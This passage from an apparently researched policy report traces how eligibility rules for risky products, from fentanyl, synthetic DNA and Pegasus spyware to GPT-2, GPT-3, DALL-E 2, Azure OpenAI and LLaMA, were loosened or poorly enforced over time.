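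About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the other group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them and had the power to impose serious penalties. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

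The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without repeat checks a factory could bribe even an auditor it had not chosen, and without random assignment auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

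### Income limits that stood still

In the cases so far, somebody applied a standard less strictly, but a standard can also weaken while everyone applies it correctly. In 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set financial minimums for "accredited investors", who may buy investments that companies sell without the usual public disclosures. An individual qualified with an income of $200,000 or a net worth of $1 million. These minimums were a rough test of whether a buyer could judge a risky investment and survive losing the money.

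Those two figures have never risen with prices. In a 2023 review of the definition, SEC staff estimated that 1.8 per cent of American households qualified in 1983 and 18.5 per cent, about 24 million households, in 2022. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the period, so an income limit with the same buying power would have been about 600,000 dollars. The share of households that qualified rose tenfold even though Congress tightened the wealth test in 2010 by excluding the value of the family home.

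This is the clearest form of passive drift, though some of it arguably did no harm. Investors can find far more information now than in 1982, which may make a lower inflation-adjusted limit reasonable. But better information does not help a household absorb a loss, and the $200,000 limit now admits people with a third of the buying power it once required. The drift did not go unnoticed, since the law has required a review every four years since 2010, but the SEC has left both figures unchanged.

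The old 195 MTOPS computer limit became stricter as technology improved, so manufacturers lobbied until officials raised it. The investor limits became looser, and the companies raising money had no reason to complain. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that commercial pressure corrects outdated limits mainly when they have become too strict.

### Gradual loosening inside organisations

Unlike the evidence above, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, follows people inside an organisation as they come to accept a looser standard. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but engineers found such damage from the second shuttle flight in 1981 onward. They analysed it, judged it tolerable,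 and flew again. Each safe return made further damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that managers mostly followed their own procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

In an access programme, the equivalent would be a reviewer who approves a good applicant with one document missing, sees nothing go wrong, and stops asking for the document. Evidence against Vaughan's account would include records showing that staff knew an exception was unsafe and hid it, which is ordinary misconduct, or reviewers who stayed as strict as before after a long run of harmless exceptions. The existing evidence is weaker because researchers usually find such cases by working backwards from a disaster, and organisations that tolerate similar oddities without harm get much less study.

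In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as having three limits: bankruptcy, overloaded staff and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both tend to move work closer to the third. People feel cost and workload every day, but they may not notice how close they are to an accident until one happens. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because removing one has no visible effect while the others still work.

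Rasmussen's model fits almost any accident after the fact, so testing it requires a prediction that could fail. For AI access, the model predicts that as the backlog grows, reviewers will spend less time on each application and approve a larger share of them, even if applicants are no better qualified. The model would be wrong about a company whose records showed steady review times and approval rates through a surge in applications, or stricter checks when staff were busiest.

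### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Competition does not always increase misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), a study summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports less misconduct among firms under competitive pressure. Those firms tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates, and misconduct weakened a firm's market position only when it had serious rivals. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even markets with many small competitors can resist misconduct, for instance if firms respond to newcomers by specialising. The garages differ from these cases because their customers wanted the violation and strangers breathed the resulting pollution. An AI customer who wants fewer refusals is in a similar position to the garages' customers. A bank that buys AI services may not want looser rules, because it could be the next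 victim of a badly vetted user.

AI companies have some reasons to be stricter than an inspection garage. They can compete on price and model quality, whereas New York had fixed the price of a test. They can also watch what customers do after approval, and large developers have public reputations to lose. Having few competitors is only limited protection, since Bennett and colleagues estimated that a garage's first nearby rival mattered about three times as much as the average one. The effect sizes in these studies do not transfer to AI, because they depend on how often cars fail or borrowers default.

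In other respects AI companies have more freedom to loosen their rules. A garage that passes a dirty car breaks the law and can lose its licence, while an AI company that approves an unsuitable applicant may break only its own rule, although it risks lawsuits and lost customers if investigators trace an attack to its model. The company can also change its rule and then apply the new one honestly, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to lie about a limit set by the state. Repeat checks like Gujarat's would catch careless approvals in an access programme but miss loosened criteria, unless the checkers also kept the old ones. If the developer chose and paid the checkers, as some future audit scheme might allow, the checkers would have the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

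## Medicines, synthetic DNA and spyware sold only to approved customers, 2009 to 2026

Makers of fast-acting fentanyl, synthetic DNA and government spyware have all worked under rules that limit who may buy their products, and have done much of the checking themselves. In this they resemble an AI developer more than Gujarat's auditors did, because the auditors worked for firms separate from the factories they measured.

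### Fentanyl for patients who already take opioids

Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine. Its fast-acting lozenges, tablets and sprays release the drug through the lining of the mouth or nose. They treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock, but they can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to opioids. Patients are therefore eligible only if they are opioid-tolerant, which the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Questions and Answers* defines as having taken 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for at least a week.

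From March 2012 the FDA required a safety programme for the whole class of drugs. Doctors and pharmacists had to enrol and retrain every two years, and each patient signed an agreement with the doctor. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a review by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, explains that the manufacturers ran the programme jointly and reported to the FDA on whether it was meeting its goals. The companies that paid for the checks and reported on them therefore also earned money from each prescription.

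The FDA weakened the main check early on. At first the doctor had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After the first-year report, the manufacturers' group and some doctors complained that this requirement unduly restricted clinical judgement. The FDA then had doctors declare instead that they understood which patients count as tolerant. The medical criterion had not changed, but a doctor could now truthfully sign for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

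Rollman, Heyward and colleagues found this exchange in 4,877 pages of documents that they obtained under freedom of information law. Their paper, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2019. The documents also show what the FDA learned each year.

| Manufacturers' report | Evidence on patients' tolerance | FDA's reply |
|---|---|---|
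| December 2013 | No direct measure | August 2014: track prescriptions to non-tolerant patients |
| December 2014 | No direct measure | August 2015: analyse insurance claims |
| December 2015 | 51% of patients not tolerant | November 2016: provide a more detailed analysis |
| December 2016 | 34.6% to 55.4% not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: the programme is not meeting its overall goal; check the method |

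The 51 per cent is 12,916 of 25,322 patients. Using the same year's report, the Inspector General puts the share of patients who were not tolerant when they first received one of the drugs at 42 per cent. The failure was large on either figure. The FDA took between seven and eleven months to reply, which left the manufacturers little time to act on each reply before their next report was due.

The programme had been measuring doctors' knowledge. In the five-year survey, 88 per cent of prescribers correctly answered that non-tolerant patients may not have these drugs. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat 65 per cent as adequate, but they had set no target for the share of patients who were ineligible. The surveys also had poor samples, because they closed after about 300 responses, when only 6 per cent of the doctors invited had replied. The manufacturers could warn, suspend or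 remove doctors who broke the rules, but they reported no cases of prescribing to non-tolerant patients and removed nobody for it.

Evidence suggests that the programme did some good. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, analysed prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Before the programme, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began, then kept falling by about 2 per cent a month. These figures are lower than the manufacturers' partly because patients counted as non-tolerant only if their doses fell short over every period examined, from 7 to 90 days before the prescription. Total prescribing dropped by 27 per cent at the start but began to rise again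 about a year later. The number of prescribing doctors stayed down, so those who remained wrote more prescriptions each.

During those years one manufacturer, Insys Therapeutics, was bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray, Subsys. The company disguised the bribes as fees for educational talks, according to the Department of Justice's 2019 press release *Opioid Manufacturer Insys Therapeutics Agrees to Enter $225 Million Global Resolution*. A physician's assistant in New Hampshire wrote no Subsys prescriptions in the drug's first year on the market. After joining the speaker scheme in May 2013, he wrote about 672 prescriptions and received $44,000, or roughly $65 each.

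Insurers provided a second check, since they were more likely to pay for Subsys if the patient had cancer pain. Insys set up a unit to get past them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts says in *Founder and Former Chairman of the Board of Insys Therapeutics Sentenced* that the unit's employees posed as staff from the doctor's office and misled insurers about diagnoses, and that the founder, John Kapoor, demanded a 100 per cent success rate. Senate investigators had a recording of one such call, The Rheumatologist reported. It was about a woman who had sought treatment for back pain, among other conditions, and later died. Insys replied that it disagreed with "certain characterizations" in the Senate report.

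A jury convicted Kapoor and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy in May 2019, and Kapoor received a 66-month prison sentence. The company's settlement resulted partly from five whistleblower lawsuits. CBS News later reported that Insys had filed for bankruptcy and might not pay the full amount. This was criminal fraud, very different from the gradual loosening that Vaughan described at NASA, but the safety programme's annual reports contained no warning of it.

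In its defence, the FDA said that far fewer people were taking the drugs. Gottlieb's *Statement from FDA Commissioner to Strengthen Requirements* gives 14,400 patients in 2012 and 4,700 in 2017. This decline meant fewer people were at risk, but the FDA's own analysis found that abuse had risen relative to the number of prescriptions since the programme began, so the drugs had not become safer for those who received them. The FDA also told the Inspector General that the manufacturers had made a good-faith effort. It could fine them for violations, but as of September 2019 it had not determined whether any had occurred.

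The FDA announced stricter rules in March 2019, more than five years after the report that half of patients were ineligible. The rules took effect two years later. Doctors had to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing. A new registry tracked every outpatient.

The revision tightened the check on one criterion but removed another, a diagnosis of cancer pain, from the programme's goals. The old programme said that the drugs should go "only to appropriate patients", which meant, among other things, patients with that diagnosis. The FDA said it had only ever meant to make sure that patients were tolerant, not to stop doctors from prescribing the drugs for other conditions, which is generally legal. The Inspector General warned that doctors might read the omission as approval of such prescribing.

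By September 2024, when the manufacturers stopped production, fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The FDA says it did not ask the manufacturers to stop. The new paperwork may have kept the drugs from people who should never have had them, or it may have discouraged doctors from treating cancer patients who needed them. The total number of patients does not show which effect was larger. FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* (2021) acknowledges that people affected by the new rules had raised concerns about how the rules were being introduced.

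### Screening by DNA synthesis companies

A laboratory can order a custom gene and receive it in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Most orders are harmless, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes the usual procedure, in which the company or a contractor checks both the sequence and the researcher who ordered it. The company then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities if it refuses.

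In 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers, agreed on a common screening protocol for its members. The US government followed in 2010 with guidance that recommends similar steps. Companies should check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason for the order, and should ask further questions if the customer or the sequence raises concern. Both the protocol and the guidance are voluntary, and no regulator checks whether companies follow them.

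DNA synthesis companies pay for screening themselves. Software does the first comparison, but a person has to review doubtful cases, and the cost of that work falls more slowly than the price of DNA. For this reason, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, predicts that screening will take up a growing share of costs. To use invented figures, a 10-dollar review adds 5 per cent to a 200-dollar order and 20 per cent to a 50-dollar one. A company that skips the review can charge less and deliver sooner, and an honest customer loses nothing by choosing it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for uniform standards, which would remove that advantage. The arithmetic shows the pressure to screen less carefully, but that pressure is hard to document at any one company because companies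 keep their screening records private.

The federal guidance also became outdated. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that the text had not changed since 2010, although what companies could make and what customers used it for had grown considerably. The health department did not revise the guidance until October 2023, so for thirteen years a company could follow every recommendation and still cover less of the risk each year.

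Nobody knows how much synthetic DNA goes unscreened. The industry consortium suggests that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity. ARI reports an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders are not screened, which may simply be the consortium's figure subtracted from 100. If so, the estimate assumes that members screen every order properly and that their share of capacity equals their share of orders.

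A test undermined the first of these assumptions. Researchers placed orders with 38 providers for DNA fragments that should have prompted questions, and 36 shipped them. Together the fragments would have been enough to produce the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. With so few refusals, the providers that shipped almost certainly included some that screen orders.

Companies that screen have two reasonable answers. The first is that two careful companies may disagree about whether the same sequence is dangerous. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, which describes the work of an industry consortium group, points out that ambiguous definitions of risk make accuracy hard to assess. The group therefore had four developers of screening software compare their results and began to build a common set of test cases. The second answer is that biosecurity researchers are legitimate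 customers, so a company that looks them up may find nothing wrong. A single test of this kind cannot distinguish a careless provider from one that checked the customer and was satisfied. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan to address this by varying both the customer and the sequence, and by studying the follow-up questions as well. Neither answer explains why nearly every company shipped, though, since follow-up questions are meant for orders that are hard to classify.

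IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not made screening common enough or good enough. It estimates that risk would fall meaningfully if roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers screened orders and outsiders could not tell which providers did not. The consortium says it already has a similar share, but of capacity rather than of providers, and a few large members can hold most of the capacity while many small providers screen nothing.

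In the United States, the rule still depended on the buyer's source of funding when ARI wrote in February 2026. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had told recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen, but no law covered other buyers. Even the federal requirement had an uncertain basis. The Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains that it came from an October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

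The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. Every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers would have to screen, and audits and adversarial tests would check that it did, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The tests matter most, because the earlier rules told companies what to look for but made nobody responsible for checking that they did.

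### NSO Group's government customers

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, a program that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Under a human rights policy it adopted in 2019, it reviewed a country's record and the agency's intended use before a sale, and wrote limits on use into the contract. In a June 2021 report, NSO said that these reviews had led it to turn down more than 300 million dollars of business, and that it had lost more than 100 million dollars in revenue by cutting off several customers for misuse.

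Sums that large suggest the review was more than a formality. But NSO paid for the reviews and lost the money when a customer failed one. It also said it could not see whom its customers were watching. After a sale it relied mostly on complaints, which people cannot make if they do not know they are under surveillance.

Israel's Defence Ministry was the outside check on NSO, which could not export Pegasus without a licence. The ministry had no share in the company's sales, but the government had other reasons to approve them. A licensing authority that uses exports to win allies may want a sale as much as the seller does. The New York Times reported in July 2021 that Israel had encouraged NSO to keep working with Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018.

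In the same month a group of news organisations published findings from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which the non-profit Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International had obtained. Reporters believed that NSO's customers had selected the numbers as possible targets. The reporters identified more than 1,000 of the people, including at least 180 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found signs of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 had been successfully infected.

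NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets, and Cybersecurity Help's *Amid Pegasus scandal, Israel bans cyber software sales to 65 countries* records its repeated denials of wrongdoing. The objection has some force, because a number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone. The result of 37 out of 67 also can't be extended to the rest of the list, since Amnesty could examine only phones whose owners agreed. But the traces on the phones are evidence whatever the list was for. An agency that uses Pegasus against a reporter because of her reporting breaks the condition on which NSO says it sells the software.

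In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against people such as journalists and activists.

Israel changed its own rules that month. Orbach (2021), in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, reported in the financial newspaper Calcalist that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. Mexico and Morocco were among those it dropped. The ministry did not announce the change, so customers and the public learned of it from a newspaper, as they might have learned of a loosening. Reuters' *Israel slashes list of countries that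 can buy cyber tech* (2021) noted that Calcalist had named no sources. According to VOI's *Israel Cuts Out Countries That Can Import Cyber Technology*, the ministry replied only that it took "appropriate measures" when buyers broke their licence terms.

India stayed on the new list, according to *Israel cut cyber export list, excluding totalitarian regimes* (Paganini, 2021), although the July findings had included the numbers of Indian journalists and opposition figures. It is also unclear whether the cut ended all sales to the 65 countries removed. The Record amended its story *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two thirds* on that point.

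People in the industry called the cut a "major blow", according to Israel Hayom's *Israel to limit sale of cyber technology to dozens of countries* (2021). The Record reports that Mark Dowd, who co-founded a rival security firm, said Israeli vendors had come to depend on such customers because they usually lacked the contacts to compete for Western governments' business. If he is right, commercial pressure led companies that could not win the safest customers to sell to riskier ones.

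In December the ministry also rewrote the certificate that buyers sign. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reported that buyers now had to promise to use the tools "for the investigation and prevention of terrorist acts and serious crimes only", and that Israel could revoke the licence or have the system shut down if they broke the promise. Forrester (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, found a more useful change in an appendix, which states that expressing an opinion or criticising the state does not in itself count as such a crime. Without that clause, a government could call its critics terrorists and claim to have kept its promise. But the certificate still relies on the customer's word, and Israel can shut down a system for misuse only after someone discovers it.

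### Strict criteria and weak checks

| | Fentanyl | Synthetic DNA | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Patient already tolerant of opioids | Real customer with a legitimate purpose | Government agency fighting terrorism or serious crime |
| Who checked | Doctors, under a programme run by manufacturers | Each DNA company or its contractor | NSO, then Israel's Defence Ministry |
| Who paid | Manufacturers | DNA companies | NSO for its own review; the state for licensing |
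| What exposed the failure | Insurance claims | Test orders | A leaked list and examined phones |
| What changed | Proof of tolerance with each outpatient prescription | Funding conditions; bills in Congress | Fewer eligible countries; a stricter pledge |

In all three schemes the written criterion stayed strict while the checking failed. Loosening is documented only in the fentanyl programme, where the FDA changed what doctors had to sign. The DNA companies' checks may have been inadequate from the start, and the available evidence does not show whether NSO's reviews became weaker or were never strong. Commercial pressure clearly explains Insys's bribes and contributed to the change in the doctors' statement, although doctors with no stake in sales had also complained. For DNA screening it is a plausible but untested explanation, and in NSO's case diplomacy may have mattered as much as revenue.

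The sellers' own figures gave little warning that the wrong people were getting the products. Drug manufacturers could cite high survey scores and no recorded violations, and NSO could cite the sales it had refused. These figures measured how the checks ran and would have been much the same whoever got the products. Outside evidence was better because it recorded who received the drug, whether the DNA arrived, and whose phone carried the spyware.

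Attestation was the weakest check. People vouched for themselves in both the doctor's revised statement and the Israeli buyer's pledge, and a dishonest signer risked nothing unless someone checked later. The attestations Anthropic accepts on staff background checks have the same weakness. Documentary proof is stronger but more burdensome, and part of the burden falls on honest customers, as it may have on cancer patients after 2021.

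Outsiders have fewer ways to test an AI access programme than they had to test the controls on fentanyl. The FDA could ask for insurance claims because insurers keep their own record of each prescription they pay for. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the log of customers' requests, and the developer or the cloud company reselling the model usually holds that log. A researcher can apply for access under controlled conditions to see what the checks miss, as the DNA testers did with their orders. But one application doesn't show what thousands of approved customers did with their access.

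## 2019 to 2024: the first restrictions on AI models and how they were lifted

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, when it had no products and so no customers to vet. The model, GPT-2, could continue a piece of writing for a page or more, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version and discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

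### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions over nine months. The last was the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
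| August | 774 million | Research with partners; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; a small gain in how convincing the text was |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this staged release was meant to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits. From May, OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with selected partners as trusted early testers. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the final version.

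Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. In November, it reported that its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on the detector alone. It published the model anyway, partly to help others study detection.

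OpenAI's argument about risk relied on a Cornell University survey that scored how credible readers found GPT-2's text, out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI called the last increase, of 0.19 points, low. But the total increase since May was 0.84 points, and most of it came with the August release. A developer that compares each release only with its previous one can accept a large total increase through a series of small ones.

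Commercial pressure explains little here, since OpenAI gave GPT-2 away. By November, the argument that comparable models were already available was also fairly strong, because two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August. Some people doubted that the model had ever justified the caution. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

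### Structured access

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from modifying it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it without direct access to it. The developer must restrict what users can do with the model and stop them from getting around those restrictions by altering the model or working out how it was built. Shevlane argued that a cloud service does both better than software on a user's own machine, because the model never leaves the developer's computers.

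Almost every access programme for restricted AI capabilities now uses structured access, which lets a developer start with a few users, watch what they do, admit more, and remove anyone who causes trouble. It also lets the developer change who is eligible by editing a form, without announcing it, whereas publishing a model is a single, public act. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning (2024)* recommended standard protocols to make structured access transparent and consistent across AI systems, but the companies in the cases that follow each wrote their own rules.

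### GPT-3, from application form to open sign-up

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI admitted only approved customers to a private trial and reviewed each product before launch (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was, since a tool that writes anything on demand is easier to abuse than one that only summarises documents.

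OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model rather than publishing it. The first was that sales would help pay for its research. It also said it intended to broaden access over time, and unlike with GPT-2, it now had a financial reason to do so.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list, so any developer in a supported country could sign up. In a blog post announcing the change, OpenAI (2021) credited its progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, and monitoring for misuse. The company continued to review finished products. On the same day it tightened its rules on use by banning adult content, because its systems could not yet reliably separate harmful requests from acceptable ones.

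OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that included advertising dubious medical products. OpenAI had also learned that its cap on the length of answers had little effect on violations. This suggests that the limited trial taught the company something, as it was meant to. But the number of abusers caught can rise because detection has improved or because there is more abuse, and OpenAI didn't publish the number it missed.

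Competitors were catching up. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened a model of similar size to the public in August 2021, and Microsoft announced its own GPT-3 service about two weeks before OpenAI dropped the waiting list. OpenAI mentioned neither. It had promised wider access in 2020 and had built specific safeguards by 2021, so the expansion was planned, though competition may have affected the date.

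OpenAI's later decision to end product reviews is harder to judge. In 2020 it had said it would use these reviews to help prevent misuse of GPT-3. On 25 October 2022 it let developers launch products without waiting for approval, a change they discussed on its forum in *New Open AI App Review Process*. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists both changes in its change log.

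OpenAI believed that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse better and reduce "up-front friction for developers", according to a developer who quoted the company in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Both claims may be true. Unlike a single review before launch, monitoring can catch a customer whose behaviour changes after approval. But only one of the two reasons concerned safety, and OpenAI published no comparison of monitoring with pre-launch review.

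### DALL-E 2 and uploaded faces

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 went through the same stages in about six months. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week. It later admitted people much faster, and DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users by late September 2022, when OpenAI opened sign-up to everyone. Most of the growth came after OpenAI introduced a paid version that summer and began to earn money from new users.

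During the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces because of the risk of deceptive images, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. On 19 September it reversed the rule and told users in an email, which Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduced. Users had asked to try outfits on themselves and edit family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using the tool to show patients possible results. OpenAI said that improvements to its safety system had made the change possible. Its content policy still told users not to upload pictures of people without their consent, but OpenAI relied on users' word that they had it.

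Four weeks before the email, Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) described it as having "next to no safety filters" and also named Midjourney as a competitor. Someone who wanted to fake a photograph of a neighbour no longer needed DALL-E, so the old rule protected the neighbour less than it had in July.

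OpenAI credited better filters instead of making this argument. PetaPixel quoted its claim that the filters now rejected more sexual, political and violent content with fewer false alarms. Those categories don't cover an ordinary-looking fake of a private person, which was part of the original worry about deception. OpenAI also cited new techniques for detecting misuse but didn't say how well they worked. The better safeguards and new competition arrived within weeks of each other, and the public evidence doesn't show which one led OpenAI to change the rule.

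### Microsoft's application forms

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft introduced a policy called Limited Access, which restricted AI services it considered sensitive. New customers had to apply before using its facial recognition, and existing customers had a year to get approval for their stated uses. The policy also covered Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice. Face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person, stayed open to everyone.

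The restriction on recognising faces has largely held. According to later documentation, Microsoft still required registration and banned use by or for US police departments, a ban dating from June 2020. In May 2024 it extended the ban on police facial recognition to its service for OpenAI's models, PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft’s Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy*.

Microsoft weakened a related promise. In 2022 it said it would retire features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup, except for controlled uses such as an app for blind people. Its later documentation listed only emotion and gender as retired, and customers with a "responsible use case" could email the company to ask for the other five. This is looser than the rule Microsoft announced, though case-by-case exceptions may be sensible, since guessing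 whether someone is smiling is less intrusive than guessing their gender.

Voice cloning stayed restricted too. An early list from a Microsoft employee, Yutong, put all features of Custom Neural Voice under Limited Access. Microsoft now lets people try a lighter version without applying. According to Microsoft's *Custom voice lite*, users must record their own voice reading set scripts, which makes it harder to submit somebody else's recording, and they need approval before using the result in business.

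In May 2026, a Microsoft moderator answering Amrutha M (2026) in *Custom Avatar* confirmed that only registered customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team were eligible for the full product. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) repeated the approval requirement in August. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* applies it to voice cloning with a newer model and also requires a recorded statement of consent from the speaker.

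The rules for avatars, synthetic presenters based on a real person, are less clear. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) announced a self-service process for making them from photographs, which replaced a slow manual one. The announcement promised avatars "in hours rather than weeks" but didn't mention whether customers still needed Limited Access approval.

### How the Azure OpenAI form disappeared

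Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud business, Azure. It launched the service in November 2021 by invitation only, and Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* gave the need for safeguards against harmful use as the reason. Customers could later apply for access, but Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* shows that only approved enterprise customers and partners qualified. They had to declare every use they planned and submit another form to add a new one.

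Microsoft dropped this requirement in 2024, probably between 21 July and 24 September. The dates come from a thread on its support forum, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* (Shitrit, 2024), which began with a customer's complaint that the links to the form were broken. On 21 July a Microsoft employee replied with a link for applying. On 24 September another customer quoted new wording that said all Azure customers were eligible, and asked whether this meant the form was no longer needed. The thread shows no reply.

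Microsoft's public log of changes to the service, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* (2025), has entries for July 2024 to February 2025 on new models, prices and even a redesigned menu, but none on the end of registration. In February 2025 a customer, Efff dd (2025), was still asking in *OpenAI per Subscription* whether the form was "GONE", and a volunteer moderator confirmed that it was. Microsoft added to the confusion by continuing to list Azure OpenAI among its Limited Access services and to tell customers, in *Data and Privacy*, to register new uses.

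Under the later rule, Microsoft requires registration only for models it designates and for customers who want to turn off content filters or change abuse monitoring. It began requiring a form for one such group, OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, in September 2024, soon after dropping the general form. *Diff Insight Report (2025)*, an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation, recorded in March 2025 that the company had also deleted the registration paragraph for o1 and its successor o3-mini.

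Microsoft improved two safeguards around the time of the general change. It introduced stronger default filters in July 2024 and announced automated reviews of suspicious use in November. The filters might have justified dropping the registration form. Microsoft announced the automated reviews at least five weeks after it dropped the form, so they could have justified that decision only if they were already running. Microsoft did not link either safeguard to the end of registration.

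The form had also lost much of its purpose, because OpenAI had sold similar models without an application since 2021. A company that Microsoft turned away could immediately buy from OpenAI instead. This is a good argument for dropping the form, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft failed to tell its customers. Registration still had one use, which was to let Microsoft compare a customer's behaviour with the purpose the customer had declared.

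### LLaMA, a restriction that lasted a week

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered them for non-commercial research only and decided on applications case by case, favouring academics, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories. Approved researchers downloaded the models themselves. On 3 March somebody posted a link to a copy on the internet forum 4chan, and from then on anyone could get it without applying.

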